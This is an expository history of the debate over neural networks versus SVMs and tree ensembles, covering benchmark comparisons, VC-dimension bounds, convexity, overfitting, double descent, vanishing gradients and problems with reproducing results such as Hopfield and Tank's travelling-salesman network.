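The largest comparison still put random forests first in 2014, two years after a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest. In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) tested 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 data sets. They took nearly all the data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers had used for decades, but left out its large-scale problems. They called random forests "clearly the best family". Three of the top five classifiers were random forests, four of the top ten were SVMs, and five of the top twenty were neural networks. On average, the best random forest reached 94.1 per cent of the highest accuracy that any classifier achieved on each data set, and the best SVM reached 92.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically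 significant.

In *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (2016), Michael Wainberg, Babak Alipanahi and Brendan Frey disputed the study's conclusion. They pointed out that the study had not held back a test set, so the data used to choose a classifier's settings could also count towards its score. It had also left out failed runs, which raises the average of any classifier that tends to crash on hard data sets. By the study's own statistical tests, random forests were not significantly more accurate than SVMs or neural networks.

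So the study does not establish that random forests were clearly best, but its broader finding survives the criticism. Several families of methods, including neural networks, performed similarly on small and medium-sized data sets of this kind. The study appeared in 2014, too late to influence anybody who discounted neural networks before 2012, but it is useful because it repeated the old kind of test after neural networks had changed computer vision. Its comparison on 121 mostly small data sets gave much the same overall result as a smaller one had in 2008.

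### What the comparisons left out

In nearly all of these problems, somebody had already turned each case into a list of measurements, such as the income and payment history of an applicant for credit. Few of the problems used raw images, and none used raw sound. Statlog's digits were originally images of 16 by 16 pixels, but most of the programs could not load 256 numbers for each of thousands of digits on a machine with 8 megabytes of memory. The project's researchers therefore averaged the pixels into a 4 by 4 grid, which removed most of each digit's shape and raised nearest neighbour's error from 2.0 to 4.7 per cent.

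A separate study of the full pictures, by Ulrich Kressel in 1991, had obtained an error rate of 1.91 per cent using a network with one hidden layer. That is much better than Backprop's 8.0 per cent on the small grid, but no real improvement on nearest neighbour's 2.0 per cent. Simard and his colleagues later also said that ordinary networks gained no clear lead, even on the full pictures. None of the comparisons included a convolutional network.

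Michie and colleagues thought that problems as large as the full digit images were "likely to be rare in most applications", which was a reasonable description of what companies did with data in 1994. They also thought it more promising to extract useful features from an image first than to classify its pixels directly. The comparisons did not test this view, and it was already in dispute because LeCun's group had published results from a network that learned its own features from pixels.

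The rankings were mostly right for the kind of problem they covered. Someone with several thousand cases, a list of measurements for each, a standard program and limited time would usually do about as well with a simpler method as with a neural network, and would finish sooner. But the rankings were weak evidence of what a network could do with raw images, because the tests included almost none. A researcher who cited them against neural networks in general was extending them to problems that the organisers had avoided for lack of computer memory.

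An SVM user could reasonably reply that the advantage on digits might have come from building knowledge about images into the method, which other methods could copy. SVM researchers had done so by adding shifted copies of the support vectors to the training data, which is how the SVM in Simard's table reached 0.6 per cent error. Up to 2003, results on small digit images were compatible with the view that any good method would work if its users built in enough knowledge about images. Larger and more varied pictures would have been a better test, but the large comparisons didn't include them.

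### Tables of measurements today

The old ranking lasted much longer for tabular data than it did for images. In tabular data, each case is a row in a table, with columns such as age, price or blood pressure. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux (2022) compared carefully tuned tree ensembles and neural networks on 45 data sets, with about 10,000 training cases in the main experiments, and found that the tree ensembles performed better.

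Part of the explanation is how the methods treat columns. A decision tree tests one column at a time, which suits a table where each column has its own meaning and some are useless. An ordinary network mixes all the columns in its first layer and has to learn which ones to ignore. When Grinsztajn and his colleagues replaced every column with a random mixture of all of them, the networks overtook the trees. A similar pattern had appeared in Statlog in 1994. When its researchers described the digits by 40 mixtures of pixels instead of 16 local averages, Backprop's error fell from 8.0 to 4.9 per cent, while that of C4.5, a decision tree program, rose from 14.9 to 18.0. Michie and colleagues found this difficult to explain. The two versions also differed in how much information they kept, so the match with the later experiment is only partial.

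Neural networks have since caught up on smaller tables, using a method that was not available in the 1990s. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues (2025) described a version of TabPFN, a network they had trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table in which only some rows are labelled, it predicts the missing labels without adjusting its weights. On tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it was more accurate within seconds than the best earlier methods, including boosted trees, were after hours of tuning.

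Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of models in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 data sets that its maintainers keep up to date. Boosted trees were still strong. Networks that learn each table from scratch had caught up with the trees when given enough time and when several networks were combined, and models trained in advance did best on the smaller data sets. In November 2025 Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, released a version for tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns and reported that it led this benchmark. Such a model has to process the labelled rows every time it is used on a new table, so it needs more memory for larger tables, and boosted trees remain a common choice for much larger ones.

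## Guarantees and convexity as reasons to prefer kernel methods

Apart from scores, the most prominent reason to switch from neural networks to SVMs around 1998 was theory. Weston's *Support Vector Machine (and Statistical Learning Theory) Tutorial* introduced the SVM as a "theoretically well motivated algorithm" before mentioning its results. At NIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning practice to alchemy because researchers did not understand many of their methods. LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* replied that the same attitude had led the community to abandon neural networks for over ten years in favour of "provable" convex methods, despite ample evidence that the networks worked.

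The theoretical case for SVMs has four steps:

1. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a classifier's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. With a bound, a researcher can certify a classifier's performance.
2. In a convex training problem, every local minimum is a global one, so everyone who solves it gets the same answer.
3. SVMs have both advantages, and neural networks have neither.
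4. Researchers should therefore prefer SVMs.

Nothing in these steps concerns how many mistakes the two methods actually make.

### VC dimension and Vapnik's bound

Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis measured a method's capacity by how many examples it could fit regardless of their labels. For example, a method might separate points in a plane with a straight line. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labelled plus or minus in eight ways, and a line can separate the pluses from the minuses in every case. However four points are arranged, there is at least one labelling that no line can separate. The VC dimension, h, is the largest number of points that, in at least one arrangement, the method can label in every possible way. It is 3 for lines in a plane and d + 1 for flat boundaries in a space with d dimensions.

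If a straight line correctly separates 1,000 points, luck is a poor explanation, because lines can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible labellings. But a perfect score from a method that could have fitted any labelling of those points is no evidence that the method has found a pattern.

Vapnik's bound puts this reasoning into numbers. In the form given by Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, it applies to problems with two classes. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

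test error ≤ training error + √((h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(δ/4)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and the test error is the error rate on an unlimited supply of new cases. The bound holds for any source of data, as long as the training examples and the new cases come from it independently. The table gives the square root for n = 60,000 (the size of the MNIST training set) and δ = 0.05.

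| VC dimension h | A rough equivalent | Square root term |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | A small method (invented) | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | The free parameters of LeNet 1 | 0.48 |
| 60,000 | The weights of LeNet-5 | 1.30 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last row gives no information. The second row gives little more, because tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5 on a two-class problem. LeNet 1 misread 1.7 per cent of the MNIST test digits. Even with h = 600, it would take about 81 million examples to bring the term down to 0.01.

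The number of weights is only a rough stand-in for h. Burges described a classifier with a single adjustable number, α, which labels x by the sign of sin(αx). Its VC dimension is infinite, because increasing α lets the wave oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on any number of suitably placed points. For standard networks, though, h tends to grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, so the table probably doesn't exaggerate their capacity.

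Vapnik recommended choosing the method with the lowest sum of the training error and the square root term. A researcher who followed this advice literally would have rejected any network with about as many weights as training examples.

### The margin and the convex training problem

A linear SVM computes w · x + b. It multiplies each measurement in x by a weight in w, adds up the products and a constant b, and classifies by the sign of the total. With labels y of +1 and −1, training means solving this problem:

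minimise ‖w‖²/2, subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The margin, the width of the empty strip between the two classes, is 2/‖w‖, so minimising ‖w‖ gives the widest strip. In the simplest case, with one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = 2, the solution is w = −2 and b = 3. This puts the boundary at 1.5 and gives a margin of 1, the whole distance between the two points.

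If the classes overlap, no w can satisfy all the conditions. The SVM then allows each example a violation ξᵢ and charges for it at a price C, which the user sets:

minimise ‖w‖²/2 + C × Σξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Training a support vector machine minimises a convex function under linear constraints, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. If there are several solutions, every point on the line segment between any two of them is also a solution. Both properties still hold when a kernel K replaces the product w · x. The trained classifier then computes Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(sᵢ, x) + b, where the sᵢ are the support vectors and training determines the αᵢ.

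A neural network with a hidden layer has no such guarantee. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. In a convex problem, the weights halfway between the original and swapped weights would have to work at least as well. In a network they usually work much worse, because they make the two units identical.

### SVMs with infinite VC dimension

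The Gaussian kernel was one of the most common choices for SVMs. It measures the similarity of two inputs as

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / (2σ²))

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. If the training points lie much farther apart than σ, each is similar only to itself, and the SVM can give every point whatever label it likes. Since this works for any number of points, the VC dimension is infinite, as Burges proved. Vapnik's bound then doesn't apply at all.

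Other kernels are hardly better. For images of 16 by 16 pixels, a polynomial kernel of degree 4 gives a flat boundary in a space of 183,181,376 dimensions, and the SVM's VC dimension is one more than that. Burges remarked that most systems with billions of parameters "would not make it past the start gate", and asked why SVMs did so well. These SVMs were far worse than LeNet-5 by the standard that counted against it. Nearest neighbour also has infinite VC dimension, and it had the lowest error on both of Statlog's digit sets.

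The margin offered a way out. Suppose all the data lie inside a ball of diameter D, and consider only boundaries with a margin of at least M. For classifiers of this kind,

h ≤ min(D²/M², d) + 1

with D²/M² rounded up to a whole number. The number of dimensions, d, matters only when it is small. If the ball is ten times as wide as the margin, h is at most 101, even in a space with 183 million dimensions, and with 60,000 examples the square root term in Vapnik's bound is 0.12.

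Burges acknowledged that this fix had gaps. The theorem covers classifiers that count any point inside the margin or outside the ball as correct, whereas an SVM has to label such points and can get them wrong. Vapnik's bound also requires researchers to fix the set of possible classifiers before they see the data, but they learn the margin only by training. John Shawe-Taylor and colleagues had proved a version in 1996 that allowed for this, but their bounds were much looser than Vapnik's. Burges concluded that no existing theory guaranteed that a given family of SVMs would be accurate on a given problem.

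He also tried the margin bound on handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and 60,000 test images. The bound was about 100 times the measured test error, too loose to be a useful guarantee. But it was useful for choosing σ, because the bound and the test error were lowest at about the same σ. For digits 2 to 9, the σ² that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the best value. A tighter bound, based on the number of support vectors, had no minimum in the range he tried, so it didn't help in choosing σ.

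Later guarantees still depended on assumptions. In *When do Support Vector Machines learn fast?*, Steinwart and Scovel (2004) started from Luc Devroye's theorem that no learning method can approach the lowest possible error at a guaranteed speed on every problem. They proved fast learning for SVMs only on problems that met assumptions about noise and about how well the kernel suited the task, and nobody could check those assumptions for photographs or handwriting.

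### The guarantee from a test set

A held-out test set already gave a better guarantee than VC bounds did. If a researcher sets aside m examples and uses them only to measure a finished classifier, its true error exceeds the measured error by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with a probability of at most δ. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.012. The formula is the same for a neural network, an SVM or a program written by hand, and it doesn't depend on the VC dimension.

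Vapnik's bound is looser than a test-set bound because it has to hold for every classifier that training might have chosen, while a test-set bound has to hold for only one. A test set becomes less reliable when people use it repeatedly to choose between methods, but even picking the best of 1,000 classifiers by test score raises the margin of uncertainty only to 0.022.

Holding out a test set leaves fewer labelled examples for training, which matters when they are scarce. But the bound is also weakest then. With 100 training examples and h = 10, its square root term is 0.67, whereas 100 held-out examples give an uncertainty of 0.12. One could fairly reply that the theory was meant to explain why learning works and to suggest better methods, and it did suggest the SVM. But anyone who defends the theory this way gives up the claim that SVMs came with a usable guarantee.

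### Large networks that did not overfit

Even a researcher who did not require a guarantee could take the bound as a warning that large networks would overfit, fitting accidents of the training data and doing badly on new cases. As late as 2000, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles called this the conventional wisdom in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*. Caruana later ran the comparisons of 2006 and 2008.

Evidence against the warning had been accumulating for a decade. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* (1990) reported careful experiments in which networks learned simple functions. In some cases the average error fell exponentially with the number of examples n, much faster than the 1/n rate that the theory of the time suggested. In 1991 G. L. Martin and J. A. Pittman trained networks on hand-printed letters and digits and found only "marginal and inconsistent indications"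 that limiting a network's capacity helped it generalise. Holden and Niranjan (1995), in *On the Practical Applicability of VC Dimension Bounds*, tested newer theories that took account of how a classifier was trained. On a vowel recognition task, the newer theories predicted the number of examples needed much better than the older ones did, though still with significant shortcomings.

Leo Breiman, a statistician who had helped invent decision trees and later introduced random forests, thought theorists were neglecting the question of why heavily parameterised neural networks don't overfit. Breiman (1995), in *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, listed it among several unanswered questions and called for far fewer theorems and more scientific inquiry. He had no stake in the networks' success, and he noted that a network at the Mayo Clinic classified images of healthy and diseased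 bones with 95 per cent accuracy, while a crude decision tree got 96 per cent on the same data. His essay is therefore good evidence that an informed outsider to the dispute could see the puzzle in 1995.

Peter Bartlett offered a partial answer in 1997. He noted that networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights, and proved that the size of the weights matters more than the size of the network. If A limits the total magnitude of the weights and the network has l layers, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as A²ˡ, however many weights there are. Doubling A in a two-layer network multiplies the requirement by 16. His bound was no tighter in practice than the margin bounds for SVMs, but it was the same kind of result, so from 1997 the third step of the argument was wrong about bounds. It was still unclear whether anyone would produce a satisfactory theory of large networks,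 and Vapnik and Larry Jackel, a colleague at Bell Labs, bet a dinner on it.

In his 1995 doctoral thesis, Radford Neal considered a neural network with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random before any training. As the number of hidden units grows without limit, and with the weights scaled to match, the functions such networks compute approach a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions defined by a measure of similarity between inputs. An infinitely wide network, treated in this way, is therefore a kernel method. Neal argued that a Bayesian had no statistical reason to limit the number of hidden units just because there was little data. Anyone who trusted kernel methods in spaces with infinitely many dimensions had little reason to reject his networks for having too many weights.

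Caruana, Lawrence and Giles tested the effect of network size directly by training networks with 2 to 800 hidden units, or about 500 to 100,000 weights, on seven problems with only 100 to 1,000 training examples each. The problems included pronouncing English text, controlling a robot arm and steering a car from camera images. They used early stopping, which halts training when the error on data kept out of training is lowest. The largest networks did as well as any on four of the problems and slightly worse on the other three, where it took many repeated runs to confirm the difference. Networks that were a little too small did worse than networks that were far too large.

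To find out why, they compared the predictions of a network with 800 hidden units, as it learned pronunciation, with those of the best smaller networks. Its predictions were most similar first to those of the best network with 10 hidden units, then 25, then 50. Backpropagation starts from small weights and needs many steps to make them large, so a big network passes through simple functions before it reaches complicated ones. The VC dimension depends on all the functions a network could represent, but early in training the network has explored only a small fraction of them.

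The result depended on the training procedure. When Caruana and colleagues used conjugate gradient, a faster way of minimising the training error, large networks badly overfitted a simple test curve. The networks trained on the seven problems also had only one hidden layer and little data, so the experiments could not show how deep networks would behave on millions of images. But they contradicted the claim that excess weights alone ruin a network.

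### What later theory changed

The dispute resumed more sharply after neural networks had overtaken kernel methods. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that convolutional networks that classified images well could also fit the same images with randomly assigned labels, as well as images of pure noise. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, this result shattered the optimism of researchers trying to derive generalisation bounds for deep networks.

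With ten classes, a network that has fitted random labels has a training error of 0 and a test error of about 0.9, the rate for guessing. A bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples has the same value for random and real labels. For the bound to hold on the random labels, its square root term must be at least about 0.9, so the bound is useless for the real ones.

This also applies to an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which can fit any labels. Burges proved this in 1998 and called the good performance of such SVMs a "striking conundrum". Many researchers therefore treated the same property as a puzzle to solve in SVMs and as a reason to avoid neural networks. They could have defended the difference by pointing out that networks had no counterpart to the margin, but Bartlett's result made that defence weak.

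Researchers also found that as a model grows, its test error can fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The older account predicts only the first fall and the rise. The error peaks near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and beyond that size it often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Double descent occurs in decision tree ensembles as well as neural networks.

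Linear regression shows the mechanism. With as many coefficients as noisy data points, usually only one solution passes through all the points, and its coefficients may be very large. With more coefficients than points, infinitely many solutions do, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients overall.

Marco Loog and colleagues pointed out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) that researchers had described this peak in simple models by around 1990. Critics of large networks could therefore have known about it, though few would have come across it. The peak could also have misled an honest experimenter. Someone who enlarged a model until it just fitted the data, saw the test error climb and stopped there would have had evidence for the old rule and no sign that enlarging the model further would reduce the error.

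In *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, Baldi traced the rule against having more parameters than data points to centuries of experience with shallow methods, mainly linear and logistic regression, and argued that the rule is completely wrong for deep models. The example of linear regression suggests that the rule wasn't reliable for shallow models either.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that none of this requires a new theory. One of the older results he relied on can be written as

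test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where P is the probability that the researcher assigned, before seeing the data, to the function that training eventually chose. The size of the whole set of functions does not appear. Suppose a trained network's function has a description 10,000 bits long, and the researcher gave such functions a probability of 2 to the power −10,000. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root term is 0.24, whether the network has 60,000 weights or 60 million. A very flexible network can therefore generalise well if its training favours functions with short descriptions. Bounds of this kind date from the 1980s, but researchers obtained useful values for large networks only decades later, so Wilson's argument shows that the older theory was compatible with large networks, which is less than showing that anyone in 1998 could have used it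 to predict their success.

### A correct theorem and a faulty inference

Vapnik's theorem was right, and none of the later experiments contradicts it. It sets an upper limit on the test error, and a limit of 1.30 is compatible with an actual error of 0.01. The mistake was to conclude that the error would be high because the limit was high.

Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues blamed a "misapplication of statistical learning theory" for the belief that large networks must overfit, in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024). Specialists had warned against this misapplication at the time. Burges wrote that the VC bound was only a guide, and that a method with a higher VC dimension could still do better on new data than one with a lower VC dimension and the same training error.

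The belief also had support apart from the theorem. High-degree polynomials do overfit, and so do networks under some training procedures. In 1990, when few people had the computing power to train a large network, it was reasonable to expect the same of networks in general. By 1997, contrary experiments, Breiman's question and Bartlett's theorem had all appeared in machine learning venues, so anyone who still relied on that expectation was ignoring evidence that was easy to find.

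### What convexity was worth

The claim about convexity was true, but it applied only once the kernel, σ and C had been chosen. People who trained an SVM on the same data could get different answers if they chose these differently. Burges called the kernel "a very big rug under which to sweep parameters".

An SVM's solution is optimal only for the quantity it minimises, and only among the classifiers that its kernel allows. With one choice of kernel, an SVM is a neural network with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit compares the input with a stored training example. Training determines the number of units and their weights, but the method of comparison stays fixed. A convolutional network learns the filters it compares the input with, which is part of why its training problem is non-convex.

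Burges illustrated the drawback of a fixed comparison with a thought experiment. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, a large class of SVMs would give exactly the same results, while the best neural networks would perform much worse. Such SVMs make no use of which pixels are neighbours, so their users have to supply that knowledge, for instance by designing special kernels. The best solution to a restricted problem can easily be worse than a fairly good solution to a richer one.

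People who used neural networks also seem to have worried less about local minima than people who didn't. In 1994 Breiman remarked that almost none of the neural network researchers seemed to worry about them. Their experience was some evidence that the minima they reached were good enough, though they couldn't tell from it how much better a network might have done.

Convexity had a practical advantage that did not depend on any theory of generalisation. When an SVM does badly, its user can rule out failed optimisation and look for the fault in the kernel, the settings or the data. Statlog's researchers could not rule out failed optimisation when their neural network did badly on printed letters.

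## Difficult training and results that would not repeat

Many researchers who tried neural networks in the 1990s could not get them to work, and others could not reproduce published results. Their complaints conflated three problems. A result might be impossible to reproduce from its paper, it might depend on settings that only an expert could find, or it might be repeatable but limited to one task.

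Each fault justifies a different kind of discounting. A reviewer can fairly reject a paper that leaves out what others need to repeat the work. A company without an expert has reason to avoid a method that needs careful tuning, but that need is weak evidence about what experts can do with the method. Only a failure to carry over to other tasks is direct evidence that an early success was isolated.

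### Vanishing gradients

Much of the trouble had a mathematical cause. To find how a weight in an early layer affects the error, backpropagation multiplies together one factor for each layer between that weight and the output. Each factor is a weight times the slope of a unit's nonlinear function. Many networks of the time used the sigmoid, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Its slope is s(x) × (1 − s(x)), which is never more than 0.25. In a chain of five such units with weights of one, the signal that reaches the start is therefore at most

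0.25⁵ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001

of its original size. Backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to this signal, so the early layers hardly learn. After ten layers, at most a millionth is left. These figures assume that every unit sits at the steepest point of its curve. At x = 4 the slope is only 0.018, and five such units reduce the signal to about two billionths.

Larger weights do not reliably solve this problem. A weight of 4 would exactly cancel a slope of 0.25, but it also multiplies the unit's input, which tends to push the unit onto the flat part of the curve. If the factors exceed one, the signal instead grows out of control. Multiplying it by 1.5 twenty times makes it about 3,300 times larger.

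The problem is worst in recurrent networks, which read a sequence and pass the values of their hidden units from one step to the next, so that every step acts as another layer. Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in 1991 in a diploma thesis in German, which few people read. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published their own analysis in English, showing that the conditions that let a standard recurrent network retain information despite noise also make the training signal vanish over many steps.

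A sceptic in 1994 could cite a proof that one kind of network would train badly. But the same analysis identified the quantity that a remedy had to control, which was the factor that multiplies the error signal as it travels back through the sequence. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory, a recurrent network whose central unit passes on its value with a weight of one and a slope of one. This keeps the factor at 1, however long the sequence.

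When the signal vanishes, the program keeps running without an error message, but the network's error stops falling. The same thing happens when the steps are too small or the program contains a mistake. Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, described a failure of this sort in a 2021 interview that Liu (2024) quoted in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*. After Hinton gave a talk at Berkeley, Norvig and his fellow graduate students wrote a neural network program from scratch. It learned "exclusive or" (answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on), and then something slightly harder. On their first real problem, it ran overnight and then for another day without converging, so they gave up and went back to knowledge-based systems.

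Norvig thought a modern computer would probably have finished the job in five seconds. He may be right, but he was recalling events from about forty years earlier, which he dated only tentatively to 1981, and his story doesn't rule out a programming mistake or a badly chosen setting. The students used their time sensibly by giving up after two days, but they learned almost nothing about whether neural networks could solve the problem.

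Mistakes are especially hard to find in neural networks because training partly compensates for them. Around 1962 Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford demonstrated Madaline I, an early network built in hardware, and discovered only afterwards that about a quarter of its circuitry was defective. Simard and colleagues warned in 2003 that incorrect programs sometimes give reasonable results. They recommended an automatic check that changes each input and weight slightly and compares the measured effect on the output with the effect backpropagation computes. Without such a check, someone who got a mediocre result could not tell whether the method or the program was at fault.

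### How researchers tested their algorithms

Neural network researchers often published claims that readers had little means of judging. Prechelt (1996), in *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, examined 414 articles from four leading neural network journals, published in 1993 and 1994. He kept the 190 that mainly presented or compared learning algorithms for practical problems, then counted the problems each algorithm was tested on and the known algorithms it was compared with. He called a problem real if its data were observations of the world, and realistic if a computer had generated them from a serious model, such as the physics of a robot arm.

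| Shortcoming | Share of the 190 articles |
|---|---|
| No experiment at all | 3% |
| No real or realistic problem | 29% |
| No real problem | 65% |
| No comparison with a known algorithm | 33% |
| Fewer than two real or realistic problems, or no comparison | 78% |

None of the articles used more than three real problems. Prechelt also counted generously, leaving out doubtful cases and accepting any reported number as a test.

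These figures justified giving little weight to a typical claim that a new training algorithm was better than the old ones. They are less relevant to the best-known successes, because the Bell Labs group had compared many methods on the same digits and NCR had run field trials before it sold the cheque readers. Prechelt's standard was also crude. A paper that tested a network only on MNIST would have failed it, even if the network beat many rivals.

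According to Salzberg (1997) in *On Comparing Classifiers*, Arthur Flexer found in 1996 that only 3 of 43 experimental papers in leading neural network journals had used separate data to choose the settings. In the other 40, the researchers either did not explain how they had chosen the settings or had adjusted them after using the test set.

Suppose a network has a true error of 10 per cent whatever its settings, and a researcher tries ten settings on the same 500 test cases and publishes the lowest error. The standard error of each measurement is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the ten measurements vary independently, the lowest will on average be about 1.5 standard errors below the true figure, at about 8 per cent. Anyone who repeats the work on new data will get about 10 per cent, so the repeat will look like a failure even if the original paper describes every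 setting correctly.

Some people suspected that the digit results had the same fault. Norvig recalled researchers discussing what to change for the sake of image number 347. He called this over-tuning, but added that the networks' lead over other methods should have counted in their favour. His interviewer remembered Daphne Koller, a Stanford specialist in graphical models, saying in about 2003 that neural networks were the best handwriting recognisers but were too "ad hoc" to focus on. Both accounts are distant memories, and Koller's remark is second-hand. There was already some evidence against heavy over-tuning, because from 1996 the cheque readers every day handled handwriting that their designers had never seen, and banks kept using them.

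### Hopfield and Tank's travelling salesman

The most famous failed attempt to repeat a result in this period involved a network that did not learn from examples. In 1985 John Hopfield, a physicist, and David Tank applied it to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. In a Hopfield network, every unit connects to every other, and the designer fixes the weights. The units then change their values step by step, never raising a quantity called the energy, until the network settles.

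For ten cities, Hopfield and Tank used 100 units, one for each pairing of a city with a position on the route. They chose the weights so that, in simplified form,

energy = a × (length of the route) + b × (penalty for breaking the rules)

where breaking the rules means, for example, visiting a city twice. If b is too small, the network settles on short routes that leave out cities. If b is too large, it finds valid routes that are far too long. In practice the penalty had several parts, each with its own number to choose.

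Smith (1999) reports in *Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, a review of this work, that Hopfield and Tank's network reached a valid route from 16 of 20 random starts, and that about half of all the runs found one of the two shortest routes known. In *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, Wilson and Pawley (1988) tried to extend the method to problems of practical size. They found no settings that gave a valid route for 64 cities, so they returned to the original ten cities and the published settings. Of their 100 runs, 15 ended in a valid route, 45 froze in an invalid one, and 40 had not settled after 1,000 steps. The 15 valid routes were only slightly better than random ones.

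Wilson and Pawley suggested that Hopfield and Tank had been "very fortunate" in their few simulations, but luck is a very poor explanation. If each run had a 15 per cent chance of producing a valid route, the probability of 16 or more successes in 20 independent runs would be about one in six billion. The two teams must have been running different procedures. Smith noted that Hopfield and Tank had omitted practical details, including how they simulated the network and when they stopped it.

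The original paper may also have contained a misprint. In *Simulation tests of the optimization method of Hopfield and Tank*, a NASA report, Paielli (1988) concluded that the paper appeared to give a key setting wrongly by a factor of about 10,000. With a reasonable value, the network performed generally as Hopfield and Tank had claimed. If the printed value was wrong, anyone who followed the paper faithfully was likely to fail. It was fair to complain that nobody could reproduce the result from the paper, but probably not to conclude that the result was false.

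Hopfield and Tank had themselves reported trouble with larger problems. With 30 cities and 900 units they found no settings that reliably gave valid routes, and their best route was considerably longer than the best one known. In 1988 other researchers mapped the settings that worked and found that the usable range narrowed as they added cities. Later work replaced the many penalties with a single one that practically guaranteed a valid route, but by then the method had a bad reputation. Smith, who had designed improved versions herself, wrote that the controversy had discouraged many researchers and that the field had never truly recovered.

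None of this had much to do with recognising digits. A Hopfield network for the travelling salesman problem has no training set, no test error and no backpropagation. Someone who counted its failure against convolutional networks had little basis for doing so beyond the fact that both were called neural networks.

### Backgammon and other special cases

Nobody seriously doubted that TD-Gammon worked. Tesauro's program used a network with one hidden layer to estimate the chance of winning from any position. After each roll, it tried every legal move and played the one that led to the best-rated position. It then shifted its earlier estimate slightly towards the later one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After about 1.5 million games against itself, one version finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games. Makers of commercial backgammon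 programs adopted similar methods.

Researchers who tried similar methods on chess and Go got much weaker players, and Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair offered an explanation in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1997). They started with a network of about 4,000 weights, all set to zero, and used neither backpropagation nor Tesauro's learning rule. At each step they made a copy of the network with small random changes and played it against the original for a few games. If the copy won most of them, they moved the original's weights slightly towards the copy's. After about 100,000 steps, the network won around 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program that Tesauro had released.

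Backgammon itself probably helped such a crude procedure learn to play fairly well. The dice force even a bad player into many different positions. Every game ends, and a weak player wins often enough that the better of two beginners is not stuck with one narrow style. Chess has no dice, so two copies of a bad player can keep repeating the same mistakes.

Tesauro replied in 1998 that his 1992 networks had done substantially better on the same benchmark, and he suggested that Pollack and Blair's crude procedure had learned only a simple linear approximation to good play. Both sides may have been right, since the dice could explain why learning by self-play succeeded at all and Tesauro's method could explain how strong the player became. Pollack and Blair had given a good reason to treat TD-Gammon as an isolated success, because backgammon had a helpful feature that other games lacked. Their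 explanation fitted the evidence for many years. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by self-play, but it used a deep convolutional network, a search of future moves and vastly more compute.

Bienenstock and Geman argued in *Comment* (1994), a response to a survey of neural networks for statisticians, that handwritten digits were another special case, a small class of essentially one-dimensional shapes with very large training sets. Nearest neighbour typically did nearly as well on them, which suggested that the networks were mostly interpolating between stored examples. Recognising objects in photographs would require a description of the image that hardly changes with lighting or viewing angle. They thought learning such descriptions from examples was "nearly impossible with realistic training sets".

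Their argument was specific, and the evidence available in 1994 supported it. But it relied on a premise about the size of a realistic training set, which could change with how much data people could collect and computers could process. They added that progress would depend more on a network's architecture than on how it was trained. They did not discuss convolutional networks, which were a step in that direction.

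### What a failed repeat proves

Failing to repeat a result is strong evidence against it only if a competent attempt would probably have succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gives a method a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and that attempts to repeat an unsound method's results fail 95 per cent of the time. If newcomers fail 70 per cent of the time even with a sound method, one failure lowers the probability that the method is sound only to 42 per cent. If they fail only 5 per cent of the time with a sound method, as might be true of a well-tested SVM program, one failure lowers it to 5 per cent.

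Other fields have had the same problem. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that tried to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and found that none succeeded from published instructions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. The laser worked, but the written descriptions left out some of what its builders knew.

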